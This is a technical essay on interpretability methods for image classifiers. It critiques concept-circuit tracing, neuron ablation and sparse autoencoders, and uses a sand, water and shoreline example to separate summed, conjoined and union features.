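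To find the concepts of a filter (a neuron, in the terms used here), they generate an image of the patterns it has learned and overlay this on a photograph. They run the combined picture through the network and record the module's scores. Repeating this for many photographs gives each filter a list of scores for every concept. For two filters in adjacent layers, they then calculate the Spearman correlation between the scores for concept i at the earlier filter and those for concept j at the later one. This correlation, ρ, compares the rank order of the scores instead of their values. Apart from a tiny constant for numerical stability, the transition from i to j is

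T(i, j) = |ρ(i, j)| / Σₜ |ρ(i, t)|

Mu and colleagues call this the probability that concept i turns into concept j. It depends only on the relative strength of the correlations. If "furry" has correlations of 0.6 with "tail", 0.3 with "claw" and 0.1 with "seal", the three transition probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Correlations of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 would give the same probabilities.

The main animal example is the seal. "Black" and "furry" lead to body parts such as "tail" and "claw", these lead to "muscle" and to habits such as "fast" and "walk", and the last step is "is seal". In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, "vertical stroke" and "curve" together lead to "cornered shape", which leads to "digit 7". Each matrix in these examples is an average over a cluster of similar filter pairs, so no single chain of filters has to contain the whole path.

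The digit example is geometrically plausible, but fur isn't part of a claw the way a stroke is part of a corner. Fur and claws are more likely linked because they occur on the same animals. If every seal photograph contains dark fur, claws and a tail, the scores for those features will rise and fall together regardless of what the filters compute.

Paths can end in "is seal" only because the researchers put animal identities at the top of the supplied vocabulary, and concepts missing from that vocabulary can't appear. The researchers also exclude transitions from a concept to itself, so if the network simply carried "furry" from one layer to the next, the graph would show only links from "furry" to other concepts. Because they take the absolute value of the correlation, two concepts also count as linked when one tends to be absent where the other is present. This happens easily because the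 module's scores for all concepts must add up to 1.

Even a filter's place in the network affects its concept scores less than one might expect. The scores for a first-layer filter come from running its altered photograph through the whole network, so they partly reflect how later layers process the picture. Mu and colleagues also found that most of the connected filter pairs in the digit network had links in both directions between simpler and more complex concepts. They interpret this as iterative refinement, but correlation has no direction, so two concepts that tend to occur together could produce the same pattern. Running the method on an untrained network, or with the concept names shuffled, would show how much of the hierarchy comes from the procedure.

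To test their method, Mu and colleagues cut the connections between linked filters. In the digit network, which separates odd from even numbers, cutting about 30% of the connections this way reduced accuracy to chance, about 50%. Cutting nearly 95% of connections from among the unlinked pairs left accuracy at about 60%. This is good evidence that the method finds important connections, but not that those connections carry the concepts "vertical stroke" and "curve".

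In the animal network, cutting linked connections reduced accuracy to as low as 40%, which the researchers describe as worse than random guessing. Other kinds of pruning reduced it to about 60%. The two answers are split 60:40, so a network that always gave the same answer would score either 60% or 40%, depending on the answer. The pruning methods may therefore differ only in which answer the damaged network defaults to.

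### Green and round in a vision transformer

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and keeps an activation vector for each. Every layer adds its output to these vectors, and the running total is called the residual stream. A later layer can therefore add a composite feature without erasing the features it came from. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces how features in this stream combine. It uses sparse autoencoders to find the features in each layer, and people name them.

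A link from an earlier feature u to a later feature d estimates how much u contributes to the class score through d:

link = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u₀)

Here m is the class score minus the average score over all classes, and u₀ is the median activation of u. Suppose "green" is 3 above its median, each unit of "green" adds 0.5 to the "Granny Smith" feature, and each unit of that feature adds 2 to the class score. The strength of the link is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. To build a graph, the program selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer below with the strongest links to them, and so on towards the input.

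For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the graph has three features per layer. Green features dominate layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6 and become features for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths receives input from both the colour and shape features, and persists to the final layer. Another graph traces a curve detector back through simpler curves and lines to colour contrasts, much like the curve circuits in InceptionV1. So transformers build complex features through at least some of the same steps as convolutional networks.

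The researchers tested circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. They kept the features in each circuit, set all others to their median values and measured how much of the class score remained. The table gives this measure, called faithfulness, averaged over circuits of different sizes, for transformers trained in three different ways.

| Circuit | Trained on class labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
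| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons chosen by their links | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features chosen by their links | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

These results are strong, especially compared with those for individual neurons. But the scores cover many circuit sizes, so they don't measure how faithful the readable graphs with three features per layer are. The researchers also removed a circuit's features from one layer and measured how much its later features fell. The average drop was about 54%, compared with 31–36% for random circuits. This supports the links as a group, but because the test removed all the chosen features in a layer at once, we can't tell which of them a later feature needs.

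A second example comes closer to testing that. In a photograph of a freight car, features for graffiti, a container and a wheel all feed a "freight car" feature. Graffiti often appears on freight cars but doesn't define them, so the researchers removed the graffiti feature. They made similar edits for six other classes with misleading cues. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since ImageNet's validation set has 50 freight cars among 50,000 images, and misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

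The other, more informative measure is the probability that a real member of the class scores higher than a picture containing only the misleading cue, averaged over the seven classes. Removing the cues raised it from 0.854 to 0.904. If the network had needed graffiti to recognise a freight car, removing that cue should have lowered the scores of real freight cars too, making them harder to distinguish from graffiti alone. So for these classes, a strong link from a concept generally did not mean that the class depended on it.

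To keep the graphs readable, the researchers average each feature over all patches, which discards the features' spatial arrangement. A graph could therefore show that sand and water feed a beach feature, but not whether the water has to be above the sand.

### Other transformer circuits

Other circuit-tracing work on transformers uses transcoders, which imitate part of a layer's computation with sparse features. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, use them to study how CLIP and DINO represent abstract concepts in icons. In one example, fire, a face and pinkish colours lead to "angry". The links can't show whether this is a conjunction, because they are calculated as if contributions roughly add up. A conjunction seems plausible here, since neither a face nor a fire usually indicates anger by itself.

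A language model compiled the vocabulary used to name features in these circuits, and a feature can receive a name only if the model has marked that concept as present in the icon. This prevents absurd labels, but it also guarantees that the names in the circuit for an icon of a burning face will refer only to things visible in the icon. Ding and colleagues report that interventions confirm the role of the intermediate features. This is evidence that those features are involved, which is weaker than evidence that the circuit requires both fire and a face.

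*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar linear decomposition to Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that processes images and text. The method relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trace contributions between whole layers of CLIP instead of between named concepts. For image patches, the computation in each layer depended mostly on that layer's own sparse features. The summary vector that CLIP uses to represent the whole image drew on many layers. Concepts from different depths might therefore combine in the summary vector even if they remain separate at every patch. The method only approximates CLIP's layers, and its errors can build up when it replaces many layers in a row.

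### Switching off one neuron at a time

Gradients estimate the effect of a small change, but in Granular Concept Circuits, Kwon and colleagues switch a neuron off completely and measure how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. They keep a link between two neurons only if the fall is unusually large and the images that most activate the two neurons overlap more than average. Each circuit starts from one neuron that responds strongly to a given photograph and follows its links forward.

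Removing the neurons in these circuits from ResNet50 reduced the average logit for 100 ImageNet photographs from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of neurons from outside the circuits reduced it only to 16.12. In a study with 33 participants, over 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome did.

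Requiring linked neurons to share top images may favour circuits that refine one concept over circuits that combine several. One circuit, for a peacock, runs from broad blue tones to blue scales and then to blue patterns on decorative objects, so its images stay similar. But if a sand neuron responded most to deserts and a beach neuron to shorelines, they could share few top images, and the method would discard the link even if the beach neuron relied on sand. Following one neuron forward also shows which neurons it feeds, but not what else feeds them, so finding a combination would require merging several circuits.

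### Why two strong links don't prove a conjunction

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only each neuron's separate effect, because testing every combination would be intractable. The other methods that link individual concepts have the same weakness. To see what they miss, suppose that photographs with neither sand nor water, sand alone, water alone and both are equally common. The table compares the values that three kinds of link would have for the idealised sum, conjunction and union of sand and water. The values for sand and water are the same.

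| Later unit | Correlation with sand | Gradient for sand at a beach | Fall when sand is removed at a beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Conjunction | 0.58 | 1 | 1 |
| Union | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

Correlation, which ConceptFlow uses, cannot distinguish a conjunction from a union, and gradients and removal cannot distinguish a conjunction from a sum. The Visual Concept Connectome is particularly prone to this problem because it measures the links into "wheel on the road" using regions that mostly contain both wheels and road.

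Unions cause a different problem. In a photograph of a beach, a unit that responds to either sand or water has no link to either one, because each makes the other redundant. A program that keeps only the strongest links would omit both, although the unit responds to nothing else. When a union combines alternatives such as dog heads facing left and right, each photograph usually contains only one of them, so its graph would show one source. Finding the union would require comparing graphs from different photographs.

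Brendel and Bethge's masking test suggests a remedy. One would remove the two concepts inside the network, separately and then together, rather than masking patches of the photograph. Adding the two separate falls and subtracting the joint fall gives 0 for the sum, 1 for the conjunction and −1 for the union. Checking pairs takes far fewer tests than trying every combination. A layer with 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, a large but tractable number, and the Granny Smith graph has only three pairs of features in each layer.

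The links in the residual replacement model also allow a first check that takes less compute. If we treat the later unit's activation as the score, the links from sand and water at a beach add up to 2 for the sum, 2 for the conjunction and 0 for the union. The actual activations are 2, 1 and 1. A mismatch suggests the unit does more than add its inputs. It doesn't prove that the inputs interact, because a unit with a threshold and only one input, such as ReLU(s − 0.5), also produces a mismatch. Mismatches could still help us choose which pairs to test.

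The Granny Smith feature would be a good one to test. The researchers report that it activates only for Granny Smiths, which suggests that it needs both colour and shape, since a feature that simply added the two would also respond to green leaves and red balls. However, their autoencoder sets all but the largest activations to zero, so it could hide weaker responses to such objects. Measuring the feature's value on limes, green leaves and red apples before the autoencoder discards small activations would show whether it needs both colour and shape.

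## Taking late activations apart with sparse autoencoders

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts to test for. It learns a large dictionary of directions from a layer's activations, then rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. An autoencoder trained on mixed5b might show whether the activation behind the beach icon splits into sand and water entries or has its own entry. But training can create a beach entry even if the layer has no beach feature, so finding one would not prove that the feature exists.

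### Reconstruction and sparsity

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the activation vector x into a list f, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x′ = W₂f + b₂

Each number in f is the activation of one dictionary entry, and the matching column of W₂ is that entry's direction. The toy models squeezed many features into a narrow layer, which made the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this overlap by expanding the layer's neurons into a longer list of entries.

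Training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 sparsity penalty, which adds up the activations of all the entries. Without the penalty, a dictionary with more entries than neurons could rebuild x in countless ways, and nothing in training would favor meaningful entries. A larger λ keeps activations lower but allows more error. Researchers usually fix each direction's length at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

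A common variant fixes the number of active entries directly, without a penalty, by keeping the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero. Researchers call the average number of active entries L0.

### Results on InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers, ending with mixed3b. Each dictionary had two to eight times as many entries as its layer had neurons. The original study, *Curve Detectors*, reports that the curve neurons in mixed3b together cover all orientations. Gorton tested those neurons with drawn curves and found gaps, several of which were filled by entries in the dictionary. So even if we failed to find a beach neuron in mixed5b, the layer could still have a beach feature.

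The dictionaries also split some neurons that had mixed responses. One neuron in mixed3b, which prefers boundaries with fur on one side, separated into an entry for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries. Another neuron, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, separated mainly into three entries, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third entry was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve entry became weaker and the two single-curve entries became stronger.

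This result may not hold for sand and water. Two curves with very different orientations presumably rarely appear at the same position, so an autoencoder with separate entries for them can use just one at a time. Sand and water often appear together, so a stronger penalty can favour an entry that combines them.

Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey. The main experiments on mixed3a and mixed3b covered only one branch of each block. Later experiments on whole blocks showed that many features were spread over several branches. In a preliminary run on mixed5b, most features were spread this way, so a study of one branch would miss part of them.

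Gorton also wrote a note on that layer, *Interpretable Features and Circuits in InceptionV1's Mixed5b* (2024). Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, credits the note with finding interpretable features in polysemantic neurons and a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b. Bozoukov's summary doesn't mention sand, water or shorelines.

Bozoukov studied the five blocks from mixed4a to mixed4e, with 16 entries per neuron (8,192 for mixed4c) and 32 active entries per position. Many of the entries Bozoukov describes respond to animals. In mixed4b they often depend on where an animal is or which way it faces, while mixed4d and mixed4e have entries for particular species. Other entries respond to colours or complex shapes.

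In one of Bozoukov's circuits, entries in mixed4b for animals facing left and animals facing right merge into an entry for animal faces in mixed4c, which then leads to separate entries in mixed4d for fluffy white dogs and for dog legs. This merger resembles the dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues read from the weights. Bozoukov's evidence shows that the entries are connected, but not whether the mixed4c entry adds its two inputs or computes their union.

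Neither Gorton's article on the early layers nor Bozoukov's reports a feature for sand, water or a shoreline. This is weak evidence that InceptionV1 has none, partly because both researchers favoured positions with large activations to save computing time, and both say that backgrounds tend to have small ones. In mixed4c, Bozoukov kept only the ten largest of each photograph's 196 vectors. Sand and water are often backgrounds, so the autoencoders' training data may have contained relatively little of either.

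Dictionaries also miss features for other reasons. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in a synthetic test. The figure for a real image classifier could be quite different, but failing to find a sand feature in a mixed5b dictionary would be weak evidence that the layer doesn't have one.

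### Splitting a neuron by what feeds it

A sparse autoencoder is trained on a layer's activations, without information about how the network computed them. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the layer below to split individual neurons, on the assumption that a neuron with two unrelated meanings has a separate circuit for each.

1. Take the 100 images that most strongly activate the neuron.
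2. For each image, estimate how much each neuron in the layer below contributed, using the same kind of attribution as the atlases (activation times gradient).
3. Group the images whose lists of contributions are similar. Each group becomes a "virtual" neuron.
4. Assign any new image to the group whose average list is closest to its own.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the second-to-last layer of several ResNets. One neuron split into a feature for lipstick and a feature for boars. Another split into two more closely related features, one for white spots on dark round objects and one for white spots on bird wings.

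To evaluate the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part relevant to the neuron and compared the crops using CLIP. Images in the same group were more alike, and images in different groups less alike, than when the researchers grouped them by the activations of the neuron's own layer. Those activations reflect everything in the image, so for a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, they also vary with whether the picture contains a boat or an aeroplane. The researchers acknowledge that they used CLIP in place of human judgement and still need to test the method with people.

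PURE would help with some kinds of merger more than others. Whether a neuron adds sand and water or requires both, its top images would all be shorelines, and the method would find the same pattern of contributions. Including images that activate the neuron weakly would help distinguish the two.

Dunes and open sea would form separate groups among the top images for a union of sand and water, but unrelated things such as lipstick and boars also form separate groups. PURE separates the routes into a neuron, but someone still has to judge whether the things those routes detect are related. The grouping algorithm also returns as many groups as the user requests, even for a neuron with only one meaning.

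### A shoreline entry without a shoreline feature

Suppose a layer has one neuron for sand, one for water and none for beaches. Of the patches that contain sand or water, 30% contain only sand, 30% only water and 40% both. Each neuron outputs 1 when its material is present and 0 otherwise, so the activation vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

A dictionary with an entry for sand and an entry for water rebuilds all three exactly. On average it uses

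0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

entries per patch. A dictionary with entries for sand only, water only and shoreline is just as accurate and always uses one. If the penalty counts active entries, training favours the shoreline entry, although the layer has no such feature.

The encoder can compute the three entries easily:

sand only = ReLU(s − w)

water only = ReLU(w − s)

shoreline = ReLU(s + w − 1)

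The last formula is a conjunction, but the autoencoder computes it and the network does not.

The usual L1 penalty adds up activations instead of counting active entries, which makes the advantage smaller. With its length fixed at 1, the shoreline direction is about (0.71, 0.71), so the entry needs an activation of 1.41 to rebuild (1, 1). The average penalty then falls from 1.4 to 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.41 ≈ 1.17, not to 1.0. In a dictionary with a fixed number of active entries, such as Bozoukov's, which keeps 32, the shoreline entry instead frees one place for something else in the patch.

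Till made this argument for language models in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), and added that a common combination can displace a rare feature. Suppose the dictionary above has room for three entries, and some other patches show only shells. With λ = 0.1, the shoreline entry reduces the loss by about 0.023 for each patch of sand or water, while a shell entry reduces it by about 0.9 for each patch of shells. Training therefore favors the shoreline entry if there are fewer than about 2.6 patches of shells for every 100 of sand or water.

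Anders and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Their data had two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes, and each input combined one feature from each set. They trained a small network to store the four features in two dimensions, then trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. The autoencoders mostly learned pairs of features, for nearly every learning rate and penalty the researchers tried.

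Anders and colleagues were surprised that this happened even more cleanly when the strengths of the two features varied independently. The L1 penalty probably explains this. Suppose the features lie along perpendicular axes, with strengths a and b between 0 and 1. Entries for the individual features have a total activation of a + b, which averages 1. Entries halfway between the axes have a total activation of √2 times the larger of a and b, which averages about 0.94. Both dictionaries normally use two entries per input, so the halfway entries lower the L1 penalty without using fewer entries.

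When 75% of the inputs contained a single feature, the autoencoders found the true features more often, but still not reliably. The same calculation now gives an average penalty of about 0.63 for the individual features and 0.77 for the pairs. Since the penalty now favors the individual features, the remaining failures seem to need another explanation, perhaps that training sometimes converges to a worse dictionary.

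The same problem may affect work with larger dictionaries. The Granny Smith feature that Kim, Kim and colleagues traced through a vision transformer came from a sparse autoencoder, so the autoencoder rather than the transformer could have combined green and round.

### How the dictionary's size changes its entries

Enlarging a dictionary often replaces one entry with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an entry for base64 text, which is data written as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, that entry became three, for letters, digits and encoded text. A water entry for mixed5b could similarly split into entries for lakes, surf and shorelines. The number of water entries in each layer would therefore be weak evidence of whether the network merges or divides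 the concept.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes an example of feature absorption, in which a dictionary entry that appears to represent American cities doesn't fire for New York or Detroit because each has its own entry. The narrower entry's direction already includes the general "city" part, so activating both would only increase the sparsity penalty.

The sand-only entry in the shoreline dictionary fires on dunes but not on beaches, although the layer's sand neuron responds equally to both. Someone who inspected only the dictionary could conclude that the network distinguishes beach sand from desert sand.

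A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but creates another problem, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. If there are too few entries for all the features, one entry may combine parts of several features that occur together. In their simplest experiments, two features lay along perpendicular directions and the dictionary had a single entry. When the features were independent, the entry matched the more common one. When the second could appear only with the first, the entry also included some of the second, and a stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent this. When the features occurred together less often than chance would predict, the entry included a negative amount of the second.

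Hedging comes from the reconstruction term, not the sparsity penalty, because reconstructing two features imperfectly can give less total error than reconstructing one perfectly. In the sand-and-water example, what the autoencoder learns depends on the number of dictionary entries. The values below are averages over patches with sand or water, for a small λ and no decoder bias.

| Entries | Best dictionary | Squared error | L1 penalty before multiplying by λ |
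|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sand and water merged | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Sand, water | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | Sand only, water only, shoreline | 0 | 1.17 |

A one-entry dictionary that represented sand alone would leave an error of 0.7, so the merged direction is better. Only the two-entry dictionary matches the layer's features. Nobody knows how many features a real layer has, so we can't tell which row applies to it.

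Chanin and colleagues also measured hedging in two language models. They trained a dictionary, added 64 entries, continued training and checked whether the old entries had moved along the new directions. Old entries affected by hedging should lose the parts that now have their own entries. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far worse with 4,096 entries or fewer, but some remained even with 65,536.

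In one case, a single added entry learned to respond to web-page code that loads style sheets. The old entry that lost most of that component responds to "rel", an attribute used mainly to link style sheets. The same procedure could test a beach entry in mixed5b. If adding entries for sand and water removed those components from the beach entry, the earlier merger would have been at least partly hedging. If nothing changed, the beach entry might still be a combination that the penalty favours.

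### The dispute over canonical units

Experiments by Leask and colleagues, mainly on the language model GPT-2 Small, suggest that sparse autoencoders don't produce what they call a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be divided further. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would reveal a network's true features.

Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by inserting entries from a larger one. Some entries reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had missed what they represented. Others increased the error because they repeated what the smaller dictionary already represented. Several of these resembled more than one of its entries, as an entry for shoreline would resemble the entries for both sand and water.

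Leask and colleagues then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first, to see whether those directions were themselves combinations. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". In their simplest illustration, a large autoencoder has one direction for "blue square", while a smaller one has separate directions for "blue" and "square".

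The second autoencoder could be applied to mixed5b and might show that a shoreline direction is close to sand plus water. This would be useful, but it wouldn't distinguish a composite made by the dictionary from a sum computed by the network. The "Einstein" example also shows that a direction can have interpretable parts and still represent something worth recognising as a whole.

The uncertainty is partly about what people want from a feature. The post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* says features should depend on the network's weights and be recognisable without the full dataset. The shoreline entry fails this test. If someone retrained the dictionary on photographs without shorelines, the saving from a shoreline entry would disappear, and the entry probably would too, even though the network's weights had not changed.

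### How defenders of sparse autoencoders reply

A combined entry is not inevitable. In experiments by Chanin and colleagues, a dictionary with one entry per feature learned the true features even when they were correlated. Anders and colleagues expect combined entries to become less of a problem as the number of possible combinations grows. Two sets of ten features contain only 20 features but form 100 pairs, so each pair appears much less often than each feature. This applies less to sand and water, because they often appear together.

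Another reply is that researchers often choose the wrong sparsity. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that a dictionary mixes correlated features if its L0 is too low or too high, and that most dictionaries in use have an L0 that is too low. In the shoreline example, the right L0 is 1.4. An autoencoder limited to one entry per patch can't represent a beach as sand plus water, so it needs a shoreline entry. Allowing an average of 1.4 entries per patch would remove that need, but wouldn't rule out the three-entry dictionary, which is just as accurate.

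Till proposed adding a training penalty on entries that point in similar directions. The shoreline direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both sand and water, so the penalty would discourage it. Anders and colleagues tried two versions on their toy model, and neither helped. Such a penalty could also remove a real beach feature if its direction overlapped with those of sand and water.

In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the first few entries must rebuild the activations by themselves, then a larger group must do so, and so on. If the smallest group had two entries, it would have to learn sand and water, but if it had only one, hedging would merge them. Chanin and colleagues therefore adjusted how much each group counts in the loss, so that absorption and hedging would partly cancel out. This recovered the features almost perfectly in a toy model with one general feature and three specific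 ones. It also improved several measures in Gemma 2 2B, although they show that one setting can't always correct both problems.

Leask and colleagues argue that a dictionary can be useful without being canonical, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. This is sensible for finding a misleading cue or choosing which photographs to inspect, but a choice based on usefulness can't show whether the network has fused two concepts. A simple probe may be better for that question. Chanin and colleagues cite a comparison in which linear probes detected concepts more accurately than sparse autoencoders, even with very few training examples.

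### Interventions that could tell the cases apart

Changing an activation and observing the output gives better evidence of whether a dictionary entry affects the model's output than inspecting the dictionary does. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) reports an entry in a vision transformer that responds to blue feathers. When the researchers suppressed its direction, the classifier's predictions shifted away from species with blue feathers. The direction therefore affects the classification as well as describing the photographs.

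The same test would be less informative for a shoreline entry. Suppose the layer has separate sand and water neurons, with activations s and w, and the "sandbar" logit is s + w. For a beach image, subtracting the shoreline entry's contribution changes the activations from (1, 1) to (0, 0), and the logit falls from 2 to 0. The effect is large because the entry accounts for both activations, even though the network uses them separately.

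Removing the sand in mixed4c and checking whether the shoreline entry switches off would also be misleading. The encoder computes this entry as ReLU(s + w − 1), which requires both materials, so the entry would switch off even if the network had kept sand and water completely separate.

The remedy is to compare the joint and separate responses, as for a single unit, but using the whole activation vector h in mixed5b before it enters the dictionary:

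leftover = h(both) − h(sand) − h(water) + h(neither)

The table shows the results for a layer with a sand neuron, a water neuron and, in three of the four cases, a third neuron that combines them. When neither material is present, all the activations are zero.

| Third neuron | Sand alone | Water alone | Both | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
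| Sum | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Conjunction | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Union | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, −1) |

In all four cases, the penalty favors including a shoreline entry in a large enough dictionary, because representing the whole vector for "both" with one entry incurs a lower penalty than using two or three. The leftover is zero whether a third neuron sums sand and water or there is no third neuron, so distinguishing these two cases would require examining the weights or the neurons' separate responses.

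A dictionary for mixed4c could still be useful here. If it had reliable entries for sand and water, an experimenter could produce the four vectors by removing those entries from beach photographs, separately and together. Using the same photograph for all four would keep the rest of the scene constant. Absorption is a risk, because removing a sand entry that doesn't fire on beaches would change nothing. Synthetic pictures of sand and water wouldn't require a dictionary, but they would look less natural.

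Some leftover is likely even without a beach feature, so a leftover that pointed in the same direction across many photographs would be stronger evidence of one. Multiplying the average leftover by the weights of the "sandbar" logit could also show whether it affects the "sandbar" score. Because no ReLU comes between mixed5b and the logits, the result is exactly the part of that score that depends on sand and water together.
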